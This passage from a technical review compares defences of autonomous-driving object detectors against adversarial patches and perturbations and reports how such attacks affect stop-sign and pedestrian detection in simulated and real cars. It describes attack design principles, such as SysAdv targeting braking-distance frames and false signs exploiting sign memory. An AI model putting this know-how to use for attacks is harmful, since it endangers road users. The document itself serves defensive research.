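The proposed solution, RobustDet, lets the detector process clean and attacked images with different weights. A small network called the discriminator examines the image first and outputs numbers π₁ to π_M that add up to 1. Each adapted layer stores M sets of weights and combines them accordingly:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

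With two sets, for example, the discriminator might output 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean image and 0.1 and 0.9 for an attacked one. Its training loss pushes the outputs for the two kinds of image apart. A fuller version of RobustDet is also trained to reconstruct the clean image from the features of the attacked one, so that the two images produce similar features.

In the original tests on PASCAL VOC, RobustDet seemed to avoid most of the trade-off. It scored 75.4 mAP on clean images, against 77.5 for an ordinary SSD and 48.0 for Zhang and Wang's method. Under a classification attack it scored 41.5, or 45.9 with reconstruction. On COCO, where reconstruction did not help, clean mAP fell from 42.0 to 36.7, while mAP under the classification attack rose from 0.4 to 20.6.

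But the whole defence depends on the discriminator. If an attacked image also makes it output 0.9 and 0.1, the detector uses mostly the weights meant for clean images. In the re-test described earlier, Li and colleagues got past the discriminator with smaller attack steps. RobustDet then scored 0.7 under the classification attack and 3.9 under the localisation attack, compared with 1.3 and 5.3 for an ordinary SSD. It had kept its clean accuracy without gaining any robustness. The original results are still cited, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ranks RobustDet above other adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images.

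### Starting from a hardened backbone

Starting from a backbone already trained on attacks improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues take such a backbone and fine-tune the whole detector on attacks, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone. The low rate keeps the fine-tuning from undoing the earlier training. With it, Faster R-CNN scored 69.7 on clean VOC images and 32.2 under a classification attack, compared with 54.2 and 21.2 at the full rate.

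To save time, they used FreeAT, which repeats each batch of images several times. Like PBCAT, it updates the attack and the detector from the same gradient calculation. The number of repetitions also affects the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, as the next table shows. The tests used new white-box attacks on each finished detector, which could change pixels by at most 8 brightness levels.

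| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean images | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| On attacks, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| On attacks, hardened backbone, 2 repetitions | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| The same, 4 repetitions | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| The same, 6 repetitions | 64.7 | 31.1 |
| Ten-step PGD, hardened backbone | 68.9 | 32.4 |

With two repetitions, the detector lost 4.7 points on clean images instead of 21.9, and it was still more robust than the one with an ordinary backbone. Four repetitions worked about as well as full PGD training, which took ten times as long. Hardening the backbone takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but hardened backbones are already available for some architectures. Even with ten times as much adversarial training on the detection images, a detector with an ordinary backbone performed far worse than one with a hardened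 backbone.

Li and colleagues suggest that a hardened backbone helps because perturbations grow as they pass through a network, so it is best to suppress them early. They tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier by hardening only the earlier or only the later half of its layers. Hardening the earlier half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD and 80.6% on clean images, compared with 9.9% and 76.2% for the later half.

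The type of detector mattered much less than the backbone. On COCO, with pixel changes limited to 4 levels, hardened versions of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone scored between 25.2 and 27.7 average precision under the classification attack. Replacing this backbone in Faster R-CNN with the newer ConvNeXt-T raised the score from 25.5 to 32.4, and clean accuracy from 49.3 to 55.4. Making the backbone deeper and the rest of the detector smaller raised both scores by about another point without slowing the detector down.

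Small objects remain a serious weakness for hardened detectors. For Faster R-CNN with a hardened ResNet-50, average precision on small objects in clean images was 15.0, compared with 24.3 for the ordinary detector, a loss of 38%. The loss on large objects was 23%. Under attack, the score for small objects fell to 5.6. A hardened detector may therefore recognise a distant pedestrian later than an ordinary detector would, even when there is no attack.

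Fog, rain and darkness could add to this loss, because they also remove the fine detail that makes small objects recognisable. But hardening might help in bad weather if it trains the detector to rely on larger shapes that remain visible. Winter and colleagues leave open how well adversarial training on standard photographs carries over to different weather, lighting and cameras.

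## Hardening compared with defences that do not train on attacks

Hardening lowers a detector's accuracy on clean images, and the detector may still fail against attacks that differ from those in its training. Other defences clean up the image before it reaches the detector, or make the detector harder to fool without training it on attacks. *AdROD*, a paper from August 2026, introduces a new defence of the same name and tests it alongside several of these defences and adversarial training, using patches that hide stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars. A detector hardened on stop signs did slightly better than the AdROD defence on stop signs but much worse on the other objects.

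### A new group of detectors for every frame

Many old patches failed in the Surrey experiment once the detector's weights had changed. AdROD changes the weights for every camera frame by drawing random numbers and turning them into ten new detectors, so an attacker never has the exact weights in use.

The random numbers go into a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. A hypernetwork that output every weight of the small YOLO model in this study would need 635 million parameters. AdROD's outputs only a small change to each layer of a detector that someone has already trained:

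$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Θ is the layer's original weight matrix. B has four columns and as many rows as Θ, and A has four rows and as many columns as Θ. For a 256 by 256 layer, Θ has 65,536 values, while B and A together have 2,048. Using B and A reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

The hypernetwork trains only on clean images, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{det,k} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_n^2$$

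The first part is the average detection loss of K generated detectors. In the second part, γ_n measures how strongly the detectors' weights in layer n correlate with each other, and β sets how much this correlation counts. The detectors therefore learn to find objects while staying different from one another.

Different weights alone gave little protection, so each detector also gets its own scrambled copy of the image. AdROD divides the image into 4-by-4-pixel blocks and rearranges the pixels within each block, in an order that comes from the same random numbers as the weights. The detectors can handle scrambled images because they train on them, but the scrambling breaks up a patch's fine pattern differently in each copy.

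The researchers tested the two parts with SysAdv, an attack designed to make a whole driving system miss a stop sign. It succeeded in 61.3% of frames when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the scrambling did, and 19.5% when both did. Scrambling the images raised the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 83.4% against an ordinary detector that had never trained on scrambled images.

Ten detectors also produce more false boxes than one, and keeping every box lowered mAP on clean images from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD-I, the more protective of two versions, recovers most of this loss by measuring how much the detectors' scores vary. Suppose four of the detectors give objectness scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 to a pedestrian with a patch, and 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to a shadow. Both average 0.5, but the variance is 0.125 for the pedestrian and 0.005 for the shadow. AdROD-I keeps every box with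 a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps a box below 0.5 only if its variance is among the ten highest in the frame. It then adds the boxes that the original detector finds in the unscrambled image.

AdROD-II saves computation by running only the original detector most of the time and tracking each object from frame to frame. Objects normally leave the view gradually, as they shrink or pass behind something. If an object vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until one detects it again.

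### Hardened on stop signs, tested on other objects

For comparison, the researchers hardened the same YOLO model on stop signs with patches. The table gives attack success rates in percent. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed the box badly. The attacker had only the weights of the undefended detector.

| Object and attack | Undefended | Hardened on stop signs | AdROD-I |
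|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 attack | 70.1 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

Hardening cut the attack success rate by more than three quarters on stop signs, by about a third on traffic lights and cars, and hardly at all on people. With a square patch, attacks on people succeeded slightly more often against the hardened detector (64.6%) than against the undefended one (58.7%). The detector seems to have learned mainly to recognise stop signs with patches on them, and much less about ignoring patches in general. Training a detector for the road should therefore include attacks on every class that matters.

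On stop signs, the hardened detector beat AdROD-I against all four attacks in the study, by 0.5 to 6 points. So adversarial training still protected best where the test matched the training.

The researchers compared their own method with baselines they had trained themselves, and they hardened each baseline on a single class of object. A carmaker would be unlikely to harden a detector on stop signs alone. The study did not include a detector hardened on all four classes, which might have closed much of the gap. On the other hand, old patches probably make the hardened detector look more robust than it is, as they did in the Surrey experiment.

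The hardened detectors also did worse when the type of attack changed. When a semi-transparent pattern covered the whole stop sign, AdROD did better than the detector hardened on stop signs at opacities up to 30%. Above that, every detector did poorly. A second baseline, hardened on people, did noticeably worse than the one hardened on stop signs.

### Clean accuracy and running time

AdROD-I loses about as much clean accuracy as hardening does. On COCO, the undefended detector scored 0.562 mAP at an IoU of 0.5, AdROD-I scored 0.541, and both hardened detectors scored 0.539. On the stricter COCO average, AdROD-I scored slightly higher, at 0.358 against 0.346 for the detector hardened on stop signs.

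The difference in running time is much larger. A hardened detector runs exactly as fast as an ordinary one, while AdROD-I takes 13.1 times as long. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the frame rate fell from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves about two metres between frames.

AdROD-II takes 1.03 times as long as the ordinary detector when there is no attack. Under attack, it averaged 5.1 times as long, or 72 milliseconds per frame (13.9 frames per second). This is within the 100-millisecond limit that the researchers cite for a driving system. AdROD-I exceeds that limit, at about 185 milliseconds per frame.

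### Tests with printed patches

The researchers attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than 4 metres. AdROD-I cut the average success rate to 2.5% and AdROD-II to 5.8%. The detector hardened on stop signs did about as well as AdROD, and the one hardened on people did far worse.

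AdROD was less successful in a third party's vehicle security challenge. A car drove at 20 km/h carrying a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames against the undefended detector, 31.0% against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II. For a second patch, made at a lower image resolution, the rates were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%.

These rates are far above the 2.5% from the private road, so the lower rate there may have depended on the camera and the size of the sign. The rates on these recordings probably come from small samples, since the first three match 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29, and the other three match 23, 7 and 11 out of 32. *AdROD* gives no results for hardened detectors on these recordings.

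AdROD also works with Faster R-CNN. Two generated detectors were enough for AdROD-I to reduce the outdoor attack's success rate from 63.5% to 9.0%, while mAP on clean images fell from 0.252 to 0.223.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how AdROD works can search for a patch that fools many of its possible detectors, much as makers of printed patches average over many viewing angles. The researchers gave this attacker the hypernetwork, the scrambling method and everything else except the random numbers drawn while driving. Searching for a patch against the original detector and two generated ones modestly raised the success rate on stop signs, from 19.5% to 25.7%.

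A patch made by searching over ten generated detectors had a success rate of only 15.3% against AdROD-I, although AdROD-I also runs ten detectors and the search should have prepared the patch better for it. The same patch succeeded in only 22.2% of frames against the undefended detector, which the search had also targeted. The researchers conclude that one patch can hardly fool so many different detectors. But the search may have been too short, and an attacker who searched longer might do better than 25.7%.

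They also attacked the disagreement rule with a patch designed to hide the stop sign and push the generated detectors towards similar objectness scores, so that AdROD-I would no longer pick out the sign as suspicious. Adding the second aim made the patch less effective against AdROD, probably because the two aims conflict. They did not test the hardened detectors against any adaptive attack, so the study cannot show which defence works better against a well-informed attacker.

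### Simulated stops

The last experiment tested the detectors in a driving simulator, where a car drove at 20 to 40 km/h towards a stop sign with a patch on it. The car began to brake once the detector found the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. When the sign had no patch, the car always stopped before the line.

With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops at higher speeds. The researchers weakened the patch by matching its brightness to the surroundings, but even with a complete match the undefended car missed more than 10% of stops at 40 km/h. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none, and AdROD-II occasionally missed one because the car passed the sign before the tracker had enough frames to detect that the sign had vanished.

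AdROD-I has a low frame rate, but it still missed no stops at 40 km/h when the simulator updated the detections only 5 to 10 times per second, while AdROD-II missed more than before. The experiment did not include a hardened detector.

AdROD protects only the detection of real objects. It does not prevent false detections of objects that aren't there, which the Surrey team and Metzen and colleagues trained against. Because AdROD keeps uncertain boxes, it might even help an attacker who wants to cause false detections, though nobody has tested this. AdROD-II also fails if the patch hides an object from the first frame onwards, because the tracker never started following that object and so cannot flag it as missing.

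### Finding and removing patches

Defences that work on the image vary far more in effectiveness from one patch to another. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single mechanism protects image classifiers against every threat, and the same appears true of detectors.

Segment and Complete (SAC), the patch remover that did little against AdvLogo, blacks out the patch and passes the rest of the image to an ordinary detector. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second step then extends the marked area to cover every square that differs from it by no more than a set share of the square's size. Suppose that share is 20% and a square patch has 10,000 pixels. If the network marks 9,000 of them and 500 pixels elsewhere, it is wrong about 1,500 pixels,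 or 15% of the patch's size, so the second step is certain to cover the whole patch.

On COCO images attacked with 100-by-100-pixel patches, an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 14.4 mAP and an adversarially trained one scored 18.6. With SAC, the score was 44.0, even though the attacker targeted both the patch finder and the detector. SAC also kept the score on clean images at 49.0, while adversarial training lowered it to 40.2.

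But SAC does train its patch finder on attacks, though not its detector. Liu and colleagues first trained the patch finder on 55,000 attacked images and then on new patches designed to fool it. Without that second stage and the completion step, the score under attack was 18.7, almost the same as for the adversarially trained detector. Most of SAC's strength therefore comes from hardening a smaller network with an easier task.

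The patch finder also has to recognise the patch. In *AdROD*'s tests, SAC cut the success rate of the wide traffic light patch from 72.9% to 13.1%, better than AdROD-I. That patch was a square of noise, the kind SAC is designed to find. The RP2 attack on stop signs uses irregularly shaped patches that look more natural, and SAC left its success rate unchanged at 70.1%. SAC takes 5.6 times as long to run as the detector alone.

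Jedi does not need examples of attack patterns. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for areas with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value v. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, one split equally between two values has 1, and one with all 256 brightness levels in equal numbers has 8. The patches examined in the Jedi paper had, on average, at least 30% higher entropy than pieces of ordinary photographs. Jedi marks the windows with the highest entropy, uses a small network to complete the shape of the patch, and paints over it with colours from around its edge.

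Jedi worked well indoors and much less well outdoors. On CASIA, a set of indoor images of people, a patch lowered average precision from 91.5 to 39.6, and Jedi restored it to 88.2. On the outdoor INRIA images, average precision fell from 53.2 to 12.2 and recovered only to 28.0. Trees and buildings also have high entropy, which is a problem for use in cars. Jedi located 38.8% of natural-looking patches on INRIA, while an older method that looks for sharp changes between pixels located 73.1%.

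An attacker can also make a smoother patch. Tarchoun and colleagues found that forcing a patch to have low entropy cut its success rate from 64% to 8%, but they tested this on an image classifier. In *AdROD*, a smooth version of the SysAdv patch succeeded in 37.5% of frames against the undefended detector, and adding Jedi raised that to 48.3%.

### Restoring the image

Another approach processes the whole image instead of looking for a patch. In December 2025, Song and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on clean photographs of vehicles. They hoped it would rebuild the scene without the noise. It recovered very little of the accuracy lost to the Perlin noise described earlier, raising YOLOv5's mAP from 0.164 to 0.170.

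The score at the looser IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.278 to 0.308, but the score at 0.75 fell from 0.168 to 0.160. The rebuilt images are less sharp, so the detector finds a few more vehicles but places their boxes less precisely. A car would have to process every frame this way, attacked or not, and the study reports no score for clean images after restoration.

Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. Such an attacker might undo most of its benefit, as happened with JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail. In tests by Liu and colleagues, compression raised mAP under a patch attack from 14.4 to 37.2, but only to 18.0 when the attacker took it into account.

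### Masking half the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) guarantees that some objects will stay visible to the detector whatever the pattern on the patch. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. If a line does not cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side, and the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds on the other.

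Many of the resulting boxes show parts of the same object. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than a share τ of it, and merges the remaining boxes that overlap. An object counts as certified if, for every possible patch position, some patch-free half yields a box b with

$$\frac{\tau\,|b| - |b \setminus b_{true}|}{|b_{true}|} > T$$

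where |b| is the area of the box, b_true is the object's true box, and |b \ b_true| is the part of b outside it. Suppose a car's true box covers 10,000 pixels, the detector finds 6,000 of them in a masked image and nothing outside, and τ is 0.8. The left side is then 0.48. ObjectSeeker may delete this box, but only if another one covers at least 4,800 of its pixels. Either way, the output contains a "car" box over at least 48% of the car.

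The guarantee covers attacks that use a single patch to hide objects. It ensures that the detector draws a box over part of the object, but the box may fit poorly. Checking the guarantee requires the true box, so a car cannot check it for a new object on the road. Xiang and colleagues certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than the earlier method DetectorGuard, which had certified about 30% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 10% on COCO against a small patch far from the object. Performance on images without a patch fell by about 1%.

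ObjectSeeker is too slow for driving at present. With ten lines in each direction it runs the detector 41 times, and in the tests in *AdROD* it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. On the Jetson computer that would be about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. ObjectSeeker also helped little when the patch lay on the object. The RP2 attack on stop signs still succeeded in 60.2% of frames, and the fixed patch on cars in 91.3%, the same as without a defence. In some of these failures, ObjectSeeker may have produced a box that covered part of the object, as its guarantee requires, but fitted too badly to count as a detection.

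### Limiting the detector's sensitivity

LipSSD, from July 2026, builds the protection into the detector. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the network can magnify a change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here g(x) is the network's output for the image x. If each of ten layers can double a change, the network can magnify it 1,024 times. The network can't magnify a change if none of its layers can. Lébé and colleagues keep most layers from magnifying changes by keeping their weight matrices close to orthogonal, since an orthogonal matrix rotates its input without stretching it. They leave the part of the network that predicts box positions unconstrained.

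On KITTI street scenes, an ordinary SSD scored 79.8 mAP on clean images and 22.9 under a classification attack. LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under attack, and a version with looser limits scored 80.0 and 53.8. PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes instead of three, was harder. Clean mAP there fell from 78.7 with the ordinary SSD to 56.6 with LipSSD, or to 65.1 with the looser limits.

However, the attacks on KITTI were very faint. The square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes could not exceed 1, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the largest allowed attack would change each colour value by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas many of the tests described earlier allowed changes of up to 8. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changed every value by half the brightness range would measure about 17, far above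 the limit of 1. LipSSD's results on KITTI therefore provide little evidence about patches.

LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but runs at the same speed. The method cannot yet limit the attention layers of transformer detectors. It also cannot start from a pretrained backbone, so it cannot use the hardened backbones that helped so much in the tests by Li and colleagues.

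### Adding hardening to these defences

SAC, ObjectSeeker and image restoration all alter the image before it reaches the detector, so they could be used with a hardened detector. Song and colleagues suggest this for their autoencoder. The detector might also need training on the altered images, and Liu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning it on images with black blocks in random places. AdROD could in principle add its random weight changes to a hardened detector. The studies above include no results for these combinations, and the losses in clean accuracy might add up.

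Lébé and colleagues combined the looser version of LipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, which uses classification and localisation attacks. They also applied this training to an ordinary SSD. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC, with a limit of 5 on the total change.

| Detector | Clean images | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Vanishing attack | Mislabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
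| Ordinary SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Looser LipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| Hardened SSD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Hardened looser LipSSD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

At this strength, limiting sensitivity gave much less protection than hardening, for about the same loss of clean accuracy. Combining the two did slightly worse than hardening alone against the two attacks used in training, and better against the others. The 15-point gain mentioned earlier comes from the mislabelling attack, and the gain against the attack that makes objects vanish was only 1.6 points.

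## From a fooled detector to the behaviour of a car

Most of the tests so far counted the frames or objects on which an attack succeeded. But a car films a stop sign in many frames as it approaches, and it can stop even if the detector finds the sign in only some of them. An attack with a high success rate may therefore leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while one that works at just the right distance may make the car fail to stop. So the benefit of hardening the detector depends on the frames in which it prevents a missed detection.

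### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs were hardly a threat to a moving car. They reasoned that a sign's size and angle in the image keep changing as the car approaches, so a perturbation that works in one frame will fail in others. They printed small stop signs, some with perturbations meant to hide them from YOLO, and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, with YOLO finding 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones.

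They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect the car.

However, they had computed each perturbation for a single photograph. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and by December three of them had made one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) looked for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence across frames recorded during many drives towards stop signs. In drive-by videos, the detector found a printed sign bearing their strongest pattern in 78 of 209 frames (37%), but found an ordinary stop sign nearby in 151 of 205 (74%), although the ordinary sign was smaller.

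The pattern worked best from further away. Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 16% of the frames taken from far and medium distances, but in 81% of those taken from nearby. The attack also needed very strong changes to the sign. Two weaker patterns fooled the detector reliably in digital videos but only occasionally in print, and patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

Stickers did work a few months later. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) kept YOLOv2 from detecting a stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames with a poster over the whole sign, and in 63.5% with two stickers. On the same videos, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 40.2% of frames with the poster and 18.9% with the stickers. They left open whether this would change a car's behaviour, since a real system would usually base its decisions on a majority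 of frames.

### Between a missed box and a missed stop

Driving systems use a tracker to link detections of the same object over time. The tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops it after R frames in a row without a detection. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that R is 6 in Baidu's Apollo and 5 in Autoware, both driving software, and 40 in a tracker from a research paper. At 20 frames per second, Apollo would drop an object after 0.3 seconds without a detection, and the research tracker would drop it after two seconds.

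Suppose an attack hides a sign in 72.5% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it hides the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.725⁶, or about 15%. For forty frames, it is about three in a million. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so long runs of misses are more likely than they would be if frames were independent.

The car also has to find the sign early enough to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs a distance of

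$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table uses the two decelerations from the 2023 study, 6.0 metres per second squared for hard braking and 3.4 for gentler braking. It leaves out any delay before the brakes act.

| Speed | Hard braking | Gentler braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

Eykholt and colleagues began each recording 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign. A car at 25 mph would have had to start braking before that point, so the 72.5% is a poor guide to whether it would have stopped.

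Other sensors and maps can catch some of the remaining errors. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may detect a pedestrian the camera missed. Wang, Luo and colleagues expect such cross-checks to make attacks harder but do not consider them a fundamental defence, and they cite an attack that targets camera and lidar together. A map can show where to expect a stop sign or a traffic light, as in the poster tests on traffic lights described earlier, but not where a pedestrian will be.

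### Counting violations instead of missed frames

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often a simulated car drove past the stop line. They first filmed printed stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random at those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed control of OpenPilot, a driver assistance system.

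The tests covered five combinations of earlier attacks and detectors at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and in 71.2% at best, but the car never crossed the line. In one case at 30 mph, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% for the RP2 attack on YOLOv2 is an average over nine distance ranges. Even without an attack, YOLOv2 never detected the sign from beyond 20 metres, and its miss rate on the ordinary sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points.

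The group then designed SysAdv, which also appeared in the AdROD tests. This attack targets the distances at which a missed detection can still cause a missed stop, and accounts for how often the sign appears at each size as the car approaches. The table compares it with the original attacks, using only speeds at which the car always stopped without an attack. FTE is another attack on stop signs.

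| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, SysAdv | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The share of missed frames rose by about a third, while violations rose from zero to about 70% on average. With only one of SysAdv's two changes, violations averaged 20% or 28%, depending on the change. The 10% figure for YOLOv5 also required an extra smoothness penalty. Violations increased with speed because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

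The earlier attacks were harmless partly because the car braked hard. In a separate test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused no violations at the higher deceleration. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. SysAdv caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs under every setting.

An earlier attack, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, was designed without accounting for the car's braking and tracking, yet it led to collisions with pedestrians in 47% of simulated runs. SysAdv raised this to 82%. The earlier pattern's average collision rate was 7% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph, so driving more slowly prevented most of the collisions.

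These were white-box attacks, and the simulator deleted each detection independently. If real misses cluster, a tracker would lose the sign more often, so the simulation may underestimate some attacks.

A hardened detector could prevent many of these violations if it found the sign a few more times before the braking point. But hardening can also reduce detection most at this distance, because the sign is still small in the image and hardened detectors are weak on small objects. If an ordinary detector first finds a sign at 40 metres and a hardened one at 30, a car travelling at 35 mph could brake more gently with the ordinary detector. With the hardened one, it would have to brake hard at every such sign, attacked or not. Wang, Luo and colleagues recommend measuring how existing defences affect the whole driving system. The simulated stops with AdROD measured this for one defence, but not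 for a hardened detector.

### Tests on production cars

Carmakers' vision systems are closed, so outsiders have to attack them as black boxes. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, tested altered speed limit signs on a production car's sign recognition system. They drove the car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those that did worked on almost every lap.

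The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. The team had shown about 1,500 candidates on a television screen to a different classifier and printed only some of the most successful ones. They counted an attack as a success if the system recognised a false speed limit or, as unexpectedly happened with some signs, froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, whereas a study of hiding attacks would count it as a success. They recorded what the system recognised, not whether the car changed its speed.

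In a larger study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that most attacks failed. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One model recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The team tried to hide the signs with three published attacks, each made separately on two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type. They drove past each sign three times and checked whether the car displayed it to the driver.

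The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about a third of cases. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the detector had far more chances to find the sign than in normal traffic.

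In a project that ran from April to August 2025, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) trained a GAN to approximate a vehicle's closed vision system by comparing the network's responses with the vehicle's. The network then produced images that made the vehicle misclassify pedestrians. In a video, the vehicle's display first shows a mannequin behind one of these images as a pedestrian, but the detection becomes unstable and finally disappears. SwRI gives no success rate and does not report how the vehicle would have driven. The project was intended for independent testing, but a manufacturer could in principle use such images to make a detector more robust.

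### Signs that the car remembers

Three of the four cars in the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues kept signs in memory for much longer than a normal tracker would. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that place. A false sign therefore has to fool the detector only briefly, while an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed the whole time the sign is in view.

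Suppose the car needs one second to memorise a sign, the sign is in view for m seconds, and the attack succeeds in each second with probability x. If the seconds are independent, the overall success rates are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign in 3% of attempts and creates a false one in 97%. The team re-evaluated earlier attacks with a fuller version of this calculation, which uses success rates measured at different distances. For white-box RP2, the success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% per sign. For an attack called SIB, the estimated success rate per sign was 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for creating a false one. The team did not test false signs on the production cars.

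Memory does not fully explain why the attacks failed on those cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Some of the attacks may not have transferred to the manufacturers' detectors.

Even modest hardening can be valuable against hiding attacks for a car with this kind of memory. If it lowers x from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of hiding a sign for five seconds falls from 59% to 8%. The chance of creating a false sign stays at about 99%, and hardening would have to lower x to about 0.02 to bring it below 10%. The Surrey team and Metzen and colleagues made their main gains against false objects, where a car that remembers signs would need almost perfect protection. False vehicles and pedestrians may be easier to reject, because a tracker usually waits for several detections in a row before accepting an object.

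### Attacks on the planned path

Some newer driving systems use a single model to turn camera images into a planned path, so there may be no separate list of detected objects to check. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four such planners. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions had a success rate of 100% against all four. A random patch also scored 100% against one planner, even though it did not change the collision rate. Success rates can therefore mislead for planners too. Across all the recorded drives, the patches had little effect on one planner, whose collision rate was at most 3.7%.

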